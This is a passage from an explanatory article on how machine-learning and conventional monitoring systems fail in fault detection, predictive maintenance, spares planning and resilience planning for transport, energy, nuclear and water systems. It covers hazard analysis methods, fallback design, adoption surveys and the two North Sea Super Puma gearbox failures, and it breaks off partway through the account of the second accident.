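# How AI fails in fault detection, predictive maintenance and resilience planning for transport, energy, nuclear and water systems

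## What these AI systems do and the ways they can be wrong

Operators of railways, aircraft, power grids, nuclear plants and waterworks use artificial intelligence (AI) to find faults in equipment, predict when parts will fail, decide how many spares to hold and prepare for emergencies. Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data. Conventional monitoring follows rules written by an engineer, such as "sound an alarm if vibration exceeds 7 millimetres per second". Both kinds draw on operational technology (the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical equipment), so their errors can have physical consequences. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts an AI failure at a bank, where a customer might get an unneeded fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at an electric or water utility,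 where customers might lose power or water. Maintenance systems usually advise people rather than control equipment directly, so the harm from their errors depends on how people use the advice.

### The four jobs

Fault detection means recognising from measurements that equipment is not working as it should. Suppose a pump at a waterworks has a shaft that turns 1,480 times a minute, or about 25 times a second, and an accelerometer on the bearing housing measures vibration. An unbalanced rotor shakes the housing once per turn, so the vibration at about 25 cycles a second gets stronger. A pit in the outer ring of a ball bearing causes vibration at a different frequency, because every ball strikes the pit as it passes. In a simple bearing the number of strikes per second is (n/2) × f × (1 − d/D), where n is the number of balls, f the turns per second, d the diameter of a ball and D the diameter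 of the circle along which the balls travel. With nine balls and a d/D of 0.2, there are about 89 strikes a second. An engineer can program a detector to monitor that frequency, or a machine-learning model can learn the pattern from past recordings.

Predictive maintenance means servicing a part when data suggest it will soon fail, instead of at fixed intervals or after it breaks. It depends on an estimate of remaining useful life, the time or use left before failure. For a train's axle bearing, a model might use temperature, vibration and distance travelled to estimate 40,000 kilometres of remaining life, with a plausible range of 25,000 to 60,000. A train that covers 10,000 kilometres a month reaches the bottom of that range in two and a half months and the central estimate in four. A depot that schedules repairs using only the central estimate will service some of its trains too late.

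Supply planning covers the spare parts, crews and reserves that repairs will need. Large power transformers are hard to plan for because a utility owns few of them and a replacement can take years to arrive. Suppose a utility has 100 similar transformers, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, and waits two years for a new one. It should expect two failures during the wait. If the failures are independent, there is about a 32% chance of three or more, which two spares would not cover. If a model wrongly estimates the yearly failure rate at 0.5%, two spares appear to have a 92% chance of being enough, and the utility has no obvious reason to buy a third.

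Resilience planning means preparing reserves, alternatives and recovery so that a service survives failures or returns quickly. Grid planners, for example, want to know which losses of transmission lines their network could not survive. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs, and simulating every pair under many conditions of weather and demand takes a lot of computing. A model can quickly score and rank the pairs so that engineers run the full simulation only on the worst few thousand. The risk is that the model gives a low score to a pair whose loss would black out a city, and engineers therefore never simulate that pair.

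### From a sensor reading to a decision

A reading from the waterworks pump passes through several stages before anyone acts on it. The accelerometer turns motion into a voltage, which a nearby device samples thousands of times a second. To limit network traffic, the device typically computes a few summaries, such as the overall vibration level and the strength at chosen frequencies, and sends those every few minutes with a time stamp. A database called a historian stores them alongside flow, pressure and motor current. The model reads a recent stretch of this data and returns a score. It may run on site or in a remote data centre. Running it remotely opens a connection out of the plant, which is one of the concerns behind the guidance on AI in operational technology that allied cyber agencies issued in December 2025. If the score exceeds a set threshold, software raises an alarm on an operator's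 screen or creates a draft work order in the maintenance system. Someone then decides whether to inspect the pump, switch to the standby, order a bearing or carry on.

An accurate model can still lead to a bad result if another step in this chain fails. A loose accelerometer measures its own rattling. A wrong clock pairs vibration readings with the wrong pump speed, and a mislabelled channel can send one pump's readings to another pump's model. The bearing can also seize while a correct work order is waiting in a queue.

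Railways often combine data from several sources before feeding it to a model. ITPro's *The future of AI-enabled railways* describes a cloud application called Insight that takes in data from measurement trains, track images and remote condition monitoring. The company that uses it claims that it gives warnings 28 days, 90 days or even a year before an expected fault. Testing that claim would require counting how many predicted faults developed and how many other faults occurred without a warning.

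When a decision turns out badly, investigators need a record of every stage. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but Wilden also names outputs that utilities cannot audit as a constraint on wider use.

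### The main types of model

A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers train it on past readings labelled with categories such as "healthy", "unbalanced rotor" or "worn bearing", and it finds the combinations of measurements that best distinguish these categories. Because it identifies the type of fault, it helps a crew bring the right parts. But unless the designers add a "none of these" category, it assigns one of the existing labels even to a fault that never appeared in training, such as a cracked shaft.

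Engineers train an anomaly detector on data from normal operation, so it needs no examples of failure, which makes it attractive where failures are rare. In one common design, the model predicts each measurement from the others, such as bearing temperature from flow, speed and air temperature, and software raises an alarm when the gap between prediction and reading stays large. The detector can raise false alarms because equipment can behave unusually without being faulty, as a pump may after an overhaul. It can also miss a defect that was already present during the training period, because the model then treats the symptoms as normal.

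A remaining-life regressor estimates a quantity, such as the days or kilometres a part has left, instead of choosing a category. Ideally it learns from records that follow parts from new until they fail, but operators replace most parts early to prevent failures. If a depot removes a bearing in good condition after 300,000 kilometres, the operator knows only that it would have lasted longer than that. If the training data record the removal as a failure, the model will learn to underestimate how long parts last.

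An optimiser searches for the plan that best meets a stated goal within stated limits, such as the fewest hours of lost supply for a fixed budget. Many optimisers don't use machine learning themselves, but they often take their inputs from models that do. The resulting plan is best only for those inputs. It also tends to put the fewest resources where the estimated risk is lowest, and some of those estimates are too low.

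Language models, which process and generate text, can read the work orders, inspection notes and incident reports that other models cannot use. The consultancy ScottMadden describes nuclear plant engineers starting from an AI-generated summary of operating experience and then validating it. ScottMadden treats this separately from task-specific machine learning, which includes condition monitoring and screening entries in the corrective action programme, a plant's formal system for recording and resolving problems. A summary can leave out an important report or include a repair that appears in no record. A language model that reads only records also has no information about a machine beyond what somebody wrote down.

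### The basic errors

Missed faults, for which the system raises no alarm in time, lead to breakdowns. False alarms, raised when there is no fault, waste crews' time, sometimes take healthy equipment out of service, and give staff a reason to ignore the next alarm.

An alarm that comes too late to prevent the failure counts as a missed fault. Whether it is too late depends on the warning period, which is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the failure. Engineers call this the P-F interval. An alarm is useful only if the delay before it sounds, plus the time the operator needs to respond, is shorter than the warning period. Suppose a bearing shows the first signs of damage 60 days before it seizes. If the model raises the alarm 45 days after those signs appear, and the part and crew take another 20 days to arrive, the repair comes five days too late. A test that only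 checks whether an alarm came before the failure would still record this as a success.

In a wrong diagnosis, the system correctly detects a fault but identifies the wrong cause. If it reports an unbalanced rotor when a worn bearing is causing the vibration, the crew may balance the rotor and close the work order while the bearing keeps wearing. This can be worse than an alarm with no diagnosis, because the closed order makes the problem look fixed.

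A silent outage occurs when the monitor stops working and nobody notices. For example, the cable to a pump's accelerometer breaks and the database keeps supplying the last good value. The model receives a steady, normal reading and raises no alarm, and the operator's screen looks the same as it would for a healthy pump. Conventional monitors fail this way too. The usual defence is a separate check that new data are arriving and that the model is still producing scores.

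Planning tools raise no alarms but make comparable errors. A supply plan can leave a depot short of a part or full of parts it will never use, and a resilience plan can omit an emergency that later happens. These errors may stay hidden for years, until someone needs the part or the emergency happens.

### Common-mode failures and cascades

One error can disable several services in two ways. In a common-mode failure, several components or services fail together because they share a weakness. If ten waterworks use the same anomaly detector and a faulty update stops it from detecting bearing damage, all ten lose that warning at once, although no waterworks has affected another. In a cascade, one failure causes others in whatever depends on it. For example, a transmission line trips, its load moves to neighbouring lines and overloads them, part of the grid loses power, and the pumps at a waterworks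 stop.

Preventing the first failure would prevent the others in a cascade, but not in a common-mode failure, where rescuing one waterworks leaves the other nine exposed. Using different models or suppliers at different sites limits common-mode failures. Reserves and barriers between services limit cascades, whose growth depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. A common-mode failure can also start a cascade. If the ten waterworks lose their pumps in the same week, hospitals and power stations that need the water may fail in turn. AI adds more ways for failures to spread because, as Pendleton and colleagues point out, it depends on the power, water and telecommunications that it helps to manage.

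### How widely operators use these systems

Official surveys don't show how many companies use AI for these tasks, because they count any use of AI. A utility with a billing chatbot counts the same as one that monitors its turbines with AI. In the European Union, data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that 20% of all companies used at least one AI technology in 2025. The share was 34% in electricity and utilities and generally below 12% in transportation and storage. In the United States, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of businesses used AI in early May 2026, but gives no separate rate for utilities or transport. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses national Census data from November 2025 to February 2026, lists transportation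 among the sectors that lag in AI use.

Counting companies may also understate how much infrastructure uses AI, since a haulier with two vans counts as much as a national railway. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by employment raised the figure to 32%.

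The more specific figures for energy come mostly from consultancies. Deloitte surveyed executives of 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026. T&D World's *Deloitte*, a trade-press account of the results, lists asset inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management as the most mature uses, with planning and system design less mature. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* gives 53% as the share of utilities that use predictive maintenance and asset monitoring tools, but a utility that uses them at only one substation could count toward that share. In India, a think tank's survey of 250 professionals found that about 35% of power generation firms had adopted AI in their core operations, according to Down To Earth's *AI adoption in India's power generation sector to rise 65 per cent*. The respondents included staff of technology companies as well as utilities,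 which makes the survey less reliable as a count of firms.

Automation that needs no machine learning can inflate such figures. For example, fault location, isolation and service restoration, which finds a damaged section of line and reroutes power around it, can run on fixed rules. According to T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'*, only 12% of North American utilities surveyed in 2026 for the equipment maker S&C Electric had fully deployed such self-healing automation.

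There appears to be no reliable figure for the share of railways or airlines that use machine learning in maintenance. The International Union of Railways (UIC) and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed only eleven companies in Europe and Asia for UIC's *The journey toward AI-enabled railway companies* (2024), according to All About Industries. Later evidence is about what rail leaders expect. In a survey by Princeton Consultants (2026), 48% of them expected AI to have a great or transformational effect on automated inspection and monitoring by 2028, and 45% expected the same for predictive maintenance. Respondents did name automated inspection among the three applications that already create value.

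There also seems to be no public count of AI use in nuclear power for 2025 or 2026. *U.S. Nuclear Industry Survey on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, by Ma, Bao and colleagues, examined operating US plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but it predates both years. A more recent exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought regulators, plant licensees and technologists together to work on a system that detects anomalies in real-time plant data. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes this application as "representative", so the exercise is evidence of regulators' interest but doesn't measure use.

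The water sector has the best-designed survey, though it also predates 2025. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* drew a random sample of 49 large US utilities and found that 12, or 24%, had used some form of AI. The uses were experimental, manual or partial, and none was a fully integrated, continuing application. Because the sample was small, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 38%. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), based on 100 water professionals, calls AI adoption "almost nonexistent". The two results are compatible, because the older survey counted any past trial at a large utility, while the newer one covered only the management of pipes, pumps and other assets. Expectations are much higher than reported use. In a voluntary survey by the American Water Works Association,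 56% of respondents anticipated some benefit from generative AI, while 49% had no policy to govern AI use.

Averages like these hide large differences between operators. According to a workshop report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), unequal resources, both within and between sectors, strongly influence who can adopt AI and manage its risks. Its recommendations include helping poorer operators with money, skilled staff and data for training models.

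## Deciding what the model may do and what happens when it is wrong

Before buying a model, an operator has to decide how much authority it will have. An advisory model informs a person, who then decides what to do. A scheduling model creates, moves or cancels maintenance work without waiting for approval. A controlling model acts on equipment, for example by slowing a pump or disconnecting a generator. More authority leaves people fewer chances to catch an error before it does harm, so before signing a contract the operator should work out how the model could fail and what would take over if it did.

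### How authority changes the harm

Suppose technicians inspect a company's generators for bearing damage every month, a model also checks for it, and each misses 20% of damaged bearings. If the model only advises, the inspections continue, and a damaged bearing goes unnoticed only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time if their errors are independent. If the model cancels the inspection of every generator it rates as healthy, nobody checks the bearings it missed, so 20% go unnoticed. That is five times as many, although the model is equally accurate in both cases.

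A controlling model can also make the damage worse. If it divides the electrical load according to each generator's condition and wrongly rates the damaged generator as healthy, it may give that generator extra load. The bearing then wears faster and the warning period shrinks.

False alarms also do more harm as the model's authority grows. With an advisory model, a technician spends an hour checking a generator that has no fault. With a scheduling model, the company takes the generator out of service and may pay for a part it doesn't need. A controlling model might disconnect the generator when demand is high and overload the others. This last risk is one reason for caution in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies, including the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's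 ACSC. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

A model's authority on paper may differ from its authority in practice. If a planner approves every recommendation without reading it, the model is in effect setting the schedule, even though its official role is to advise. Managers can look for this by counting how often planners reject or change its recommendations.

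The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a finer scale, with five "notional" levels, in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*. Level 0 has no AI. At Level 1, AI assists decisions that would not affect plant safety, security or control. At Level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets each one and carries it out. At Level 3, AI makes such decisions and conducts operations under human oversight, and at Level 4 it does so without relying on any oversight. Scheduling models are hard to place on this scale. A model that cancels the inspection of a safety pump doesn't operate any equipment, but nobody vets its decision, so it belongs nearer to Level 3 than Level 2.

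The NRC also separates automation from autonomy. A reactor protection system is automation, because it acts when a measurement passes a limit that engineers set in advance. In an autonomous system, training determines when the system acts and what it does. Either kind of system can shut down a reactor, but an engineer can read the fixed limit and test the system on either side of it.

Slides from the NRC (2026) describe a way to match regulatory scrutiny of condition monitoring to risk. Reviewers consider the component's importance to safety, the consequences of an incorrect action or malfunction, how proven the technology is, and whether the monitoring describes, diagnoses or predicts. A technical report for the NRC gives the example of an anomaly detector with little authority. It is meant to alert staff, who then decide what to do.

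Network design can enforce limits on what a model may do. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out of the operational technology network to the AI system without giving that system persistent access back in. A model with no route for sending commands can't act on equipment. It might still cancel an inspection, because the maintenance system usually runs on the business network. The operator has to restrict the model's permissions there separately.

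### Listing the failures: FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a long-standing method for finding how a system can fail and deciding which failures to address first. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes it in seven steps. Analysts list what each part is supposed to do, then the ways it could fail to do it. For each failure, they identify the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. They then identify the cause and score how often it is likely to occur. Next, they identify the existing controls and score how well those would detect the failure. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, then recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

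Suppose a model's function is to warn of bearing damage in a generator. One failure mode is that it gives no warning. The effect is that the bearing seizes while the generator is running, which the analysts score 8 for severity. A likely cause is that the training data contained no examples of this type of damage, and they score its occurrence 4. The existing control is a monthly inspection, which would catch only some of the damage, so they score detection 6. The risk priority number is 8 × 4 × 6 = 192. Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale as running from least to most likely. However, the multiplication works only if a high score means the failure is hard to detect, which is the usual convention.

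The same table can show the effect of giving the model more authority. If the model is allowed to cancel the monthly inspection, the detection score might rise from 6 to 9 and the risk priority number from 192 to 288, even though the model itself is the same.

Multiplying the scores can also mislead. A failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets the same total, 60, as one with scores of 2, 6 and 5, even though the first might kill someone and the second would only waste a few hours. Analysts should therefore review every failure with a high severity score, whatever its total. The occurrence score is especially unreliable for a model that nobody has installed yet. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that failure probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people do not fail at random. For example, a model that misreads a vibration pattern once will usually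 misread it every time.

### Looking for unsafe decisions: STPA

FMEA starts from parts that fail, but accidents can happen when every part works as its designers intended. In Leveson and Thomas's account, the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft was lost this way. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect touchdown so that software could shut off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced false touchdown signals, which the software requirements did not mention, and the software shut off the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the crash from a misleading signal, through a wrong estimate of where the craft was, to a command that was unsafe in the air. The lander ran conventional software, not machine learning, but the lesson applies to a maintenance model because it also turns sensor readings into an estimate of the equipment's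 condition, which someone then acts on.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases by examining decisions and the information behind them. A buyer could apply its four steps to a generator as follows.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as injury, a wrecked generator or a site without power. They then list the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that could lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, such as "the generator runs with a damaged bearing" or "the site has less generating capacity than it needs". Finally, they rewrite each hazard as a constraint that forbids it, such as "the generator must not run with a damaged bearing".

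Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls the generator and what information comes back. Here a planner orders a repair, a crew carries it out, sensors measure the generator, and the model turns the measurements into a score on the planner's screen. The score shapes the planner's beliefs about the generator's condition, and the planner acts on those beliefs.

The analysts then take each control action and consider four ways it could be unsafe. For "take the generator out of service for repair", the results might be:

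- The planner does not order it, and a damaged generator keeps running.
- The planner orders it while another generator is already out of service, and the site lacks power.
- The planner orders it too late, after the bearing has seized, or too early, before the new bearing has arrived.
- The outage ends too soon, before the crew has confirmed the repair, or lasts too long because the crew is waiting for a part it doesn't need.

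Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the planner might leave a damaged generator running because a broken sensor cable has stopped the readings without triggering an alert, and the score still looks normal. From this they write requirements the buyer can put in a contract, such as "the screen must show the age of the latest reading" and "the system must not cancel an inspection on the basis of a reading more than 24 hours old".

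The model's place in the diagram depends on its authority. An advisory model supplies information to the planner, so its errors appear in the last step as causes of a bad decision. A scheduling or controlling model makes decisions itself, so the analysts consider the four kinds of unsafe action for it too. Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts list an unsafe action even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work.

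How much better STPA is than older methods remains disputed. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. However, they advocate STPA, and for details of some comparisons they refer readers to workshop presentations. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied STPA and an older method to the development of image-generating AI, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. Image generation involves different hazards from infrastructure, so those hours are only a rough guide, but they suggest that most buyers could find the time for a first analysis.

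The same researchers warn that results can differ drastically with the scope of the analysis. A buyer who analyses only the model will miss the broken cable, the bearing that arrived late and the planner who has stopped reading recommendations.

It is also unclear whether methods designed for conventional equipment suit machine learning. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about using FMEA and STPA for the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and concluded that the methods could give useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. They also cite an earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, based on eight interviews, which concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine-learning systems. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) gives one reason. Engineers can normally trace the cause of a conventional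 part's failure from information about failures in operation, because they understand how the part is specified and built. A learned model's failure may be caused by its training data, so a buyer needs the supplier to explain where the data came from and which faults they include.

### Completing the generator example

CISA and ASD's ACSC illustrate their advice with a fictional organisation that is considering AI-based predictive maintenance for an industrial generator. The goal is to detect potential failures 30 days in advance. Success means 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a combined measure of how productively equipment runs. The only risk they list is replacing equipment too early.

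Premature replacement wastes money, but a missed fault could wreck the generator and cut off power. In the example, predictive failure detection must be "reliable" and erroneous alarms should be rare, but neither term is defined. The only number in the example's safety and security requirements is an 80% limit on network bandwidth use.

The 30-day goal also needs checking against the warning period for each type of fault. A worn bearing might show signs for 60 days, but some electrical faults develop in hours, so no model can detect them 30 days ahead because they have not yet begun. Thirty days' notice might be too short if a replacement part takes four months to arrive.

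An organisation could even meet the downtime target while its generators became less reliable. Suppose they are out of service for 400 hours a year, 300 for planned maintenance and 100 because of breakdowns. If the model cuts planned maintenance to 180 hours by cancelling work, and breakdowns rise to 120 hours, total downtime falls by 25% to 300 hours, but breakdown time rises by 20%. The organisation should set separate targets for planned maintenance and breakdowns.

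The table below adds four errors to those in the example. The effects and fallbacks are illustrative, and an operator would adapt them to its own site.

| Error | Effect | How staff would notice | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fault: a bearing is failing and the model raises no alarm | The generator breaks down in service, and the bearing may damage the shaft | A fixed vibration alarm sounds, a technician finds heat or noise on a routine round, or the generator stops | A conventional protection device shuts the generator down and a standby unit takes the load |
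| Late alarm: the model gives 5 days' notice and the part takes 20 days to arrive | The site loses the generator for at least 15 days or runs it at greater risk | After each repair, an engineer compares the alarm date with the first sign of damage in the stored data | The operator reduces the load, hires a temporary generator and pays for faster delivery |
| Wrong component: the model blames the cooling fan for heat from a bearing | The crew replaces a sound fan and returns a damaged generator to service | The old fan shows no wear, and the temperature stays high after the repair | The work order stays open until readings return to normal, and a technician makes a separate diagnosis |
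| Silent outage: the model stops receiving new readings | Any new fault goes unseen while the screen shows a healthy generator | A separate program finds that readings are old or have stopped varying, or a planned test signal produces no alarm | The screen changes to "not monitored" and technicians take readings by hand within a set time |

Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies do suggest ways to monitor a predictive maintenance system, including logging all inputs and outputs and checking the model's downtime predictions for statistical outliers. The outlier check would help if the predictions became erratic, but it could easily miss a silent outage, because a prediction that never changes may never be an outlier.

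### Designing the fallback

#### Independent protection

A generator normally has a trip, a device that shuts it down when speed, temperature or vibration passes a fixed limit. The model should not be able to change that limit, delay the trip or switch it off. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety from two international standards bodies, covers this use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls.

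The trip protects less against the model's errors if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose the model misses 10% of dangerous faults and the trip fails to act on 1%. If those failures are independent, the two fail together on 0.1% of dangerous faults. If both also rely on a vibration sensor that is broken 2% of the time, they fail together on more than 2% of dangerous faults, over 20 times as often. The operator should check whether the model and the trip share sensors, cables, power supplies, clocks or networks.

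Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 aircraft battery malfunction that shows how easily designers overlook a shared power supply. A ventilation system should have cleared the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it, so its valves could not operate. The ventilation system was conventional, but a fallback for a machine-learning model can lose power in the same way.

A protective trip may save the generator from destruction, but the site still loses power unless another source can carry the load. A trip also responds only to what it measures, so a vibration trip does not protect against slow damage to electrical insulation.

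#### A known safe state

The operator has to decide in advance what state the equipment should go into when the model is wrong or unavailable. Stopping is often safe for a pump with a working standby, but not for a hospital's only generator during a blackout.

The equipment can also detect its situation incorrectly. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an airliner whose software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, unless it detected that the aircraft was on the ground. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid and the software did not detect the landing, so the pilots could not use the reversers and the aircraft ran off the end. Blocking the reversers was dangerous on the runway, although it was safe in the air. A rule for a generator likewise needs to cover each situation in which the generator runs.

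For a scheduling model, the safe state is usually a return to fixed inspection intervals, which requires staff. Suppose a company has 90 generators and used to inspect each one every three months, which is 30 inspections a month. With the model, it inspects each one every nine months, or 10 a month, and reduces its crew to match. If the model then fails, about 60 generators are immediately overdue under the old rule. The remaining crew can't keep up with the 30 inspections that fall due each month or clear the backlog. The fallback works only if the company has kept spare inspection staff or can hire trained inspectors quickly.

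#### A switch-off that the operator controls

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to negotiate contracts that leave them in control and specify when they can disable AI features. The agencies also suggest asking whether the product can run on site without a continuous internet connection. If the off switch works only through the supplier's website, the operator cannot use it when the network is down.

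The person on shift should be able to switch off the model without a manager's approval. Doing so should leave the sensors, fixed alarms and data storage running. The procedure also has to cover decisions the model has already made, since a cancelled inspection stays cancelled unless someone restores it.

The agencies recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For the generator, an operator might switch off the model after an hour without new readings, after a failed test signal, or after the trip stops a generator that the model rated as healthy. The operator should also set conditions for switching the model back on, or a busy shift may restart it before anyone has found the cause.

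#### Drills

A drill can reveal that a written procedure depends on a password nobody has or an instrument with a flat battery. A supervisor could disconnect a sensor at a quiet time and measure how long staff take to notice, then switch off the model and measure how long they take to produce a set of manual readings. If a bearing can seize four hours after its first fixed alarm and manual readings take six hours, the fallback is too slow. Drills also slow the loss of manual skill that comes with relying on automation.

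CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as their own senses, separate temperature or vibration sensors, and voltage readings. They also recommend adding AI failures to incident response plans. Their guidance does not include drills of the fallback, so an operator could follow the guidance and still have a plan that nobody has tried.

### What the December 2025 guidance leaves vague

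The guidance lists ten risks, most of which go beyond the generator example. Four can make the model's output wrong: cyberattack, poor data, drift and a lack of reliability, including made-up information. Three make errors harder to handle: outputs that nobody can explain, alarms that distract operators, and overreliance on AI. The other three are added complexity, poor compatibility with existing equipment and difficulty complying with regulations. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

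Their advice on failsafes is sound but general. AI systems should "fail gracefully", and operators should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should know how to bypass or replace the AI system, and operators should limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. In a press release about the guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) summarised the advice on human involvement as keeping a human in the loop for "critical decisions".

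None of this specifies which decisions are critical, how quickly a person must be able to respond, or how poor the model's performance must be before staff switch it off. A manager might not see cancelling an inspection as critical, but it can let a fault through just as a wrong command can. The agencies recommend using alternative sensors in some cases but do not require the fallback to have its own sensors and power supply. They advise operators to understand the rates of false alarms and missed faults, and to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults, but their worked example contains neither figure.

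Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because the guidance covers every kind of critical infrastructure and no single vibration limit or response time would suit both a dam and a railway. The agencies could still have had the fictional organisation choose its own numbers, to show readers how. The guidance is also voluntary, so an operator that wants a supplier to meet a maximum missed-fault rate or provide a local off switch has to write those terms into the contract.

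## Gathering data when serious failures are rare

Once an operator has settled what a model may do, it needs data to train the model. Whether training is worth attempting depends on whether the sensors can register the fault and whether the stored data contain examples of it.

A fault is observable if it changes some measurement by more than that measurement varies in healthy equipment, and does so early enough for someone to act. At a waterworks, a thermometer on a pump's motor casing may show no change while a crack grows through the shaft. No model could then find the crack in the thermometer's readings, even with ten years of them. A vibration sensor on the bearing housing might register the crack, but if no shaft has cracked at that waterworks, the sensor's recordings contain no examples. An anomaly detector could still raise an alarm, but a classifier trained on those recordings could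 not name the fault.

A company can also have plenty of examples of a fault that its sensors cannot detect. A classifier trained on those records will still find a pattern, perhaps that four of the five pumps that broke had been running at night. Because the pattern is a coincidence, the model will not reliably predict the next failure.

### Two failures of the same gear

A helicopter's main gearbox slows the engines' rotation to a speed the rotor can use. In the EC 225 LP, a large helicopter that carried workers to offshore oil platforms, the gearbox reduces about 23,000 turns a minute to 265, according to *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In the last stage, eight planet gears roll around a central gear inside a toothed ring. Each planet gear turns on a roller bearing, and the inside of the gear is the bearing's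 outer race, the track the rollers run on.

On 1 April 2009, one of these second-stage planet gears broke on G-REDL, an AS332 L2 Super Puma flying to Aberdeen from a North Sea platform. On 29 April 2016, another broke on LN-OJF, an EC 225 LP, near Turøy in Norway. Both gears broke because a fatigue crack had grown under repeated loading. Each time, the gearbox burst and the main rotor came off, killing all 16 people on G-REDL and all 13 on LN-OJF.

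Both helicopters had two conventional monitoring systems. The first used chip detectors, which are magnetic plugs that collect steel particles from the gearbox oil. A particle that bridges a gap of about 2.3 millimetres completes a circuit and triggers a warning. The detectors depend on spalling, in which a damaged bearing surface sheds flakes of metal. The second, a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), measures vibration with accelerometers on the gearbox and reduces it to numbers called condition indicators, some of which have fixed alert limits. Machine learning played no part in either accident, but the accidents matter to anyone who wants to train a model, because the model would have had the same sensors and records.

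### G-REDL: a lost warning

*Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), written for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, dates the first sign to 24 March, eight days before the crash. HUMS recorded 667 warnings that day from the chip detector near the planet gears. The memory card that carried the data to a computer on the ground had not closed down properly, possibly because it was full. The computer loaded the data but displayed no alerts and printed no health report. Staff could have found the warnings only by opening the detailed menus for each detector. The operator had seen the card problem before but said it had not known the full consequences.

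The card worked the next day, and an alert appeared after the morning's first flights. When the helicopter returned from its second series of flights, engineers checked the detectors and found no particles. The data from those flights showed another 94 warnings. An engineer looked again and found a single particle, 2.88 millimetres long and 0.8 millimetres wide.

The maintenance manual required the engineers to open the part of the gearbox that holds the planet gears and collect any other particles, but they did not. They had telephoned the manufacturer, whose specialist understood that the particles came from a different part of the gearbox, and they took the manufacturer's emailed advice as a complete list of what to do. The advice referred them to a general procedure for identifying particles, which had written descriptions but no photographs. Using it, they judged the particle to be silver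 or cadmium plating, which the procedure listed as unimportant, and cancelled a planned replacement of the gearbox. The particle was a piece of the gear that was about to fail, and the helicopter crashed 36 flying hours later.

This warning was missed twice, first because of a card error, which caused a one-day delay, and then because of a misreading. The misreading did more harm because the right people had already received the alert and had the particle.

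After that, engineers checked the chip detectors at every turnaround in Aberdeen and found no more particles. A ring of magnets inside the gearbox, meant to stop debris from spreading, also kept it from reaching the other detectors. The next chip warning came about three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure. A recording from the cockpit microphone later showed that the sound of the gearbox had changed about 20 seconds before that warning, too faintly for anyone to hear. A model trained on this sound could have detected the damage, but it would have given less than four minutes' warning, over open sea.

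The 667 warnings would also have been hard to use as training data, because they do not mean that 667 particles reached the detector. Investigators considered whether one loose particle had repeatedly made and broken the circuit, but thought this unlikely, and they could not rule out a recording fault. Someone labelling the data would have had to choose between "severe damage" and "faulty detector" without knowing which was right.

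### LN-OJF: no warning at all

In its *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018), the Accident Investigation Board Norway found no malfunction in the chip detectors and no missed inspection. Engineers had examined the detectors six times in the 260 flying hours since the gearbox was installed, most recently about 15 hours before the crash, and found no particles. The vibration data showed no abnormal trend.

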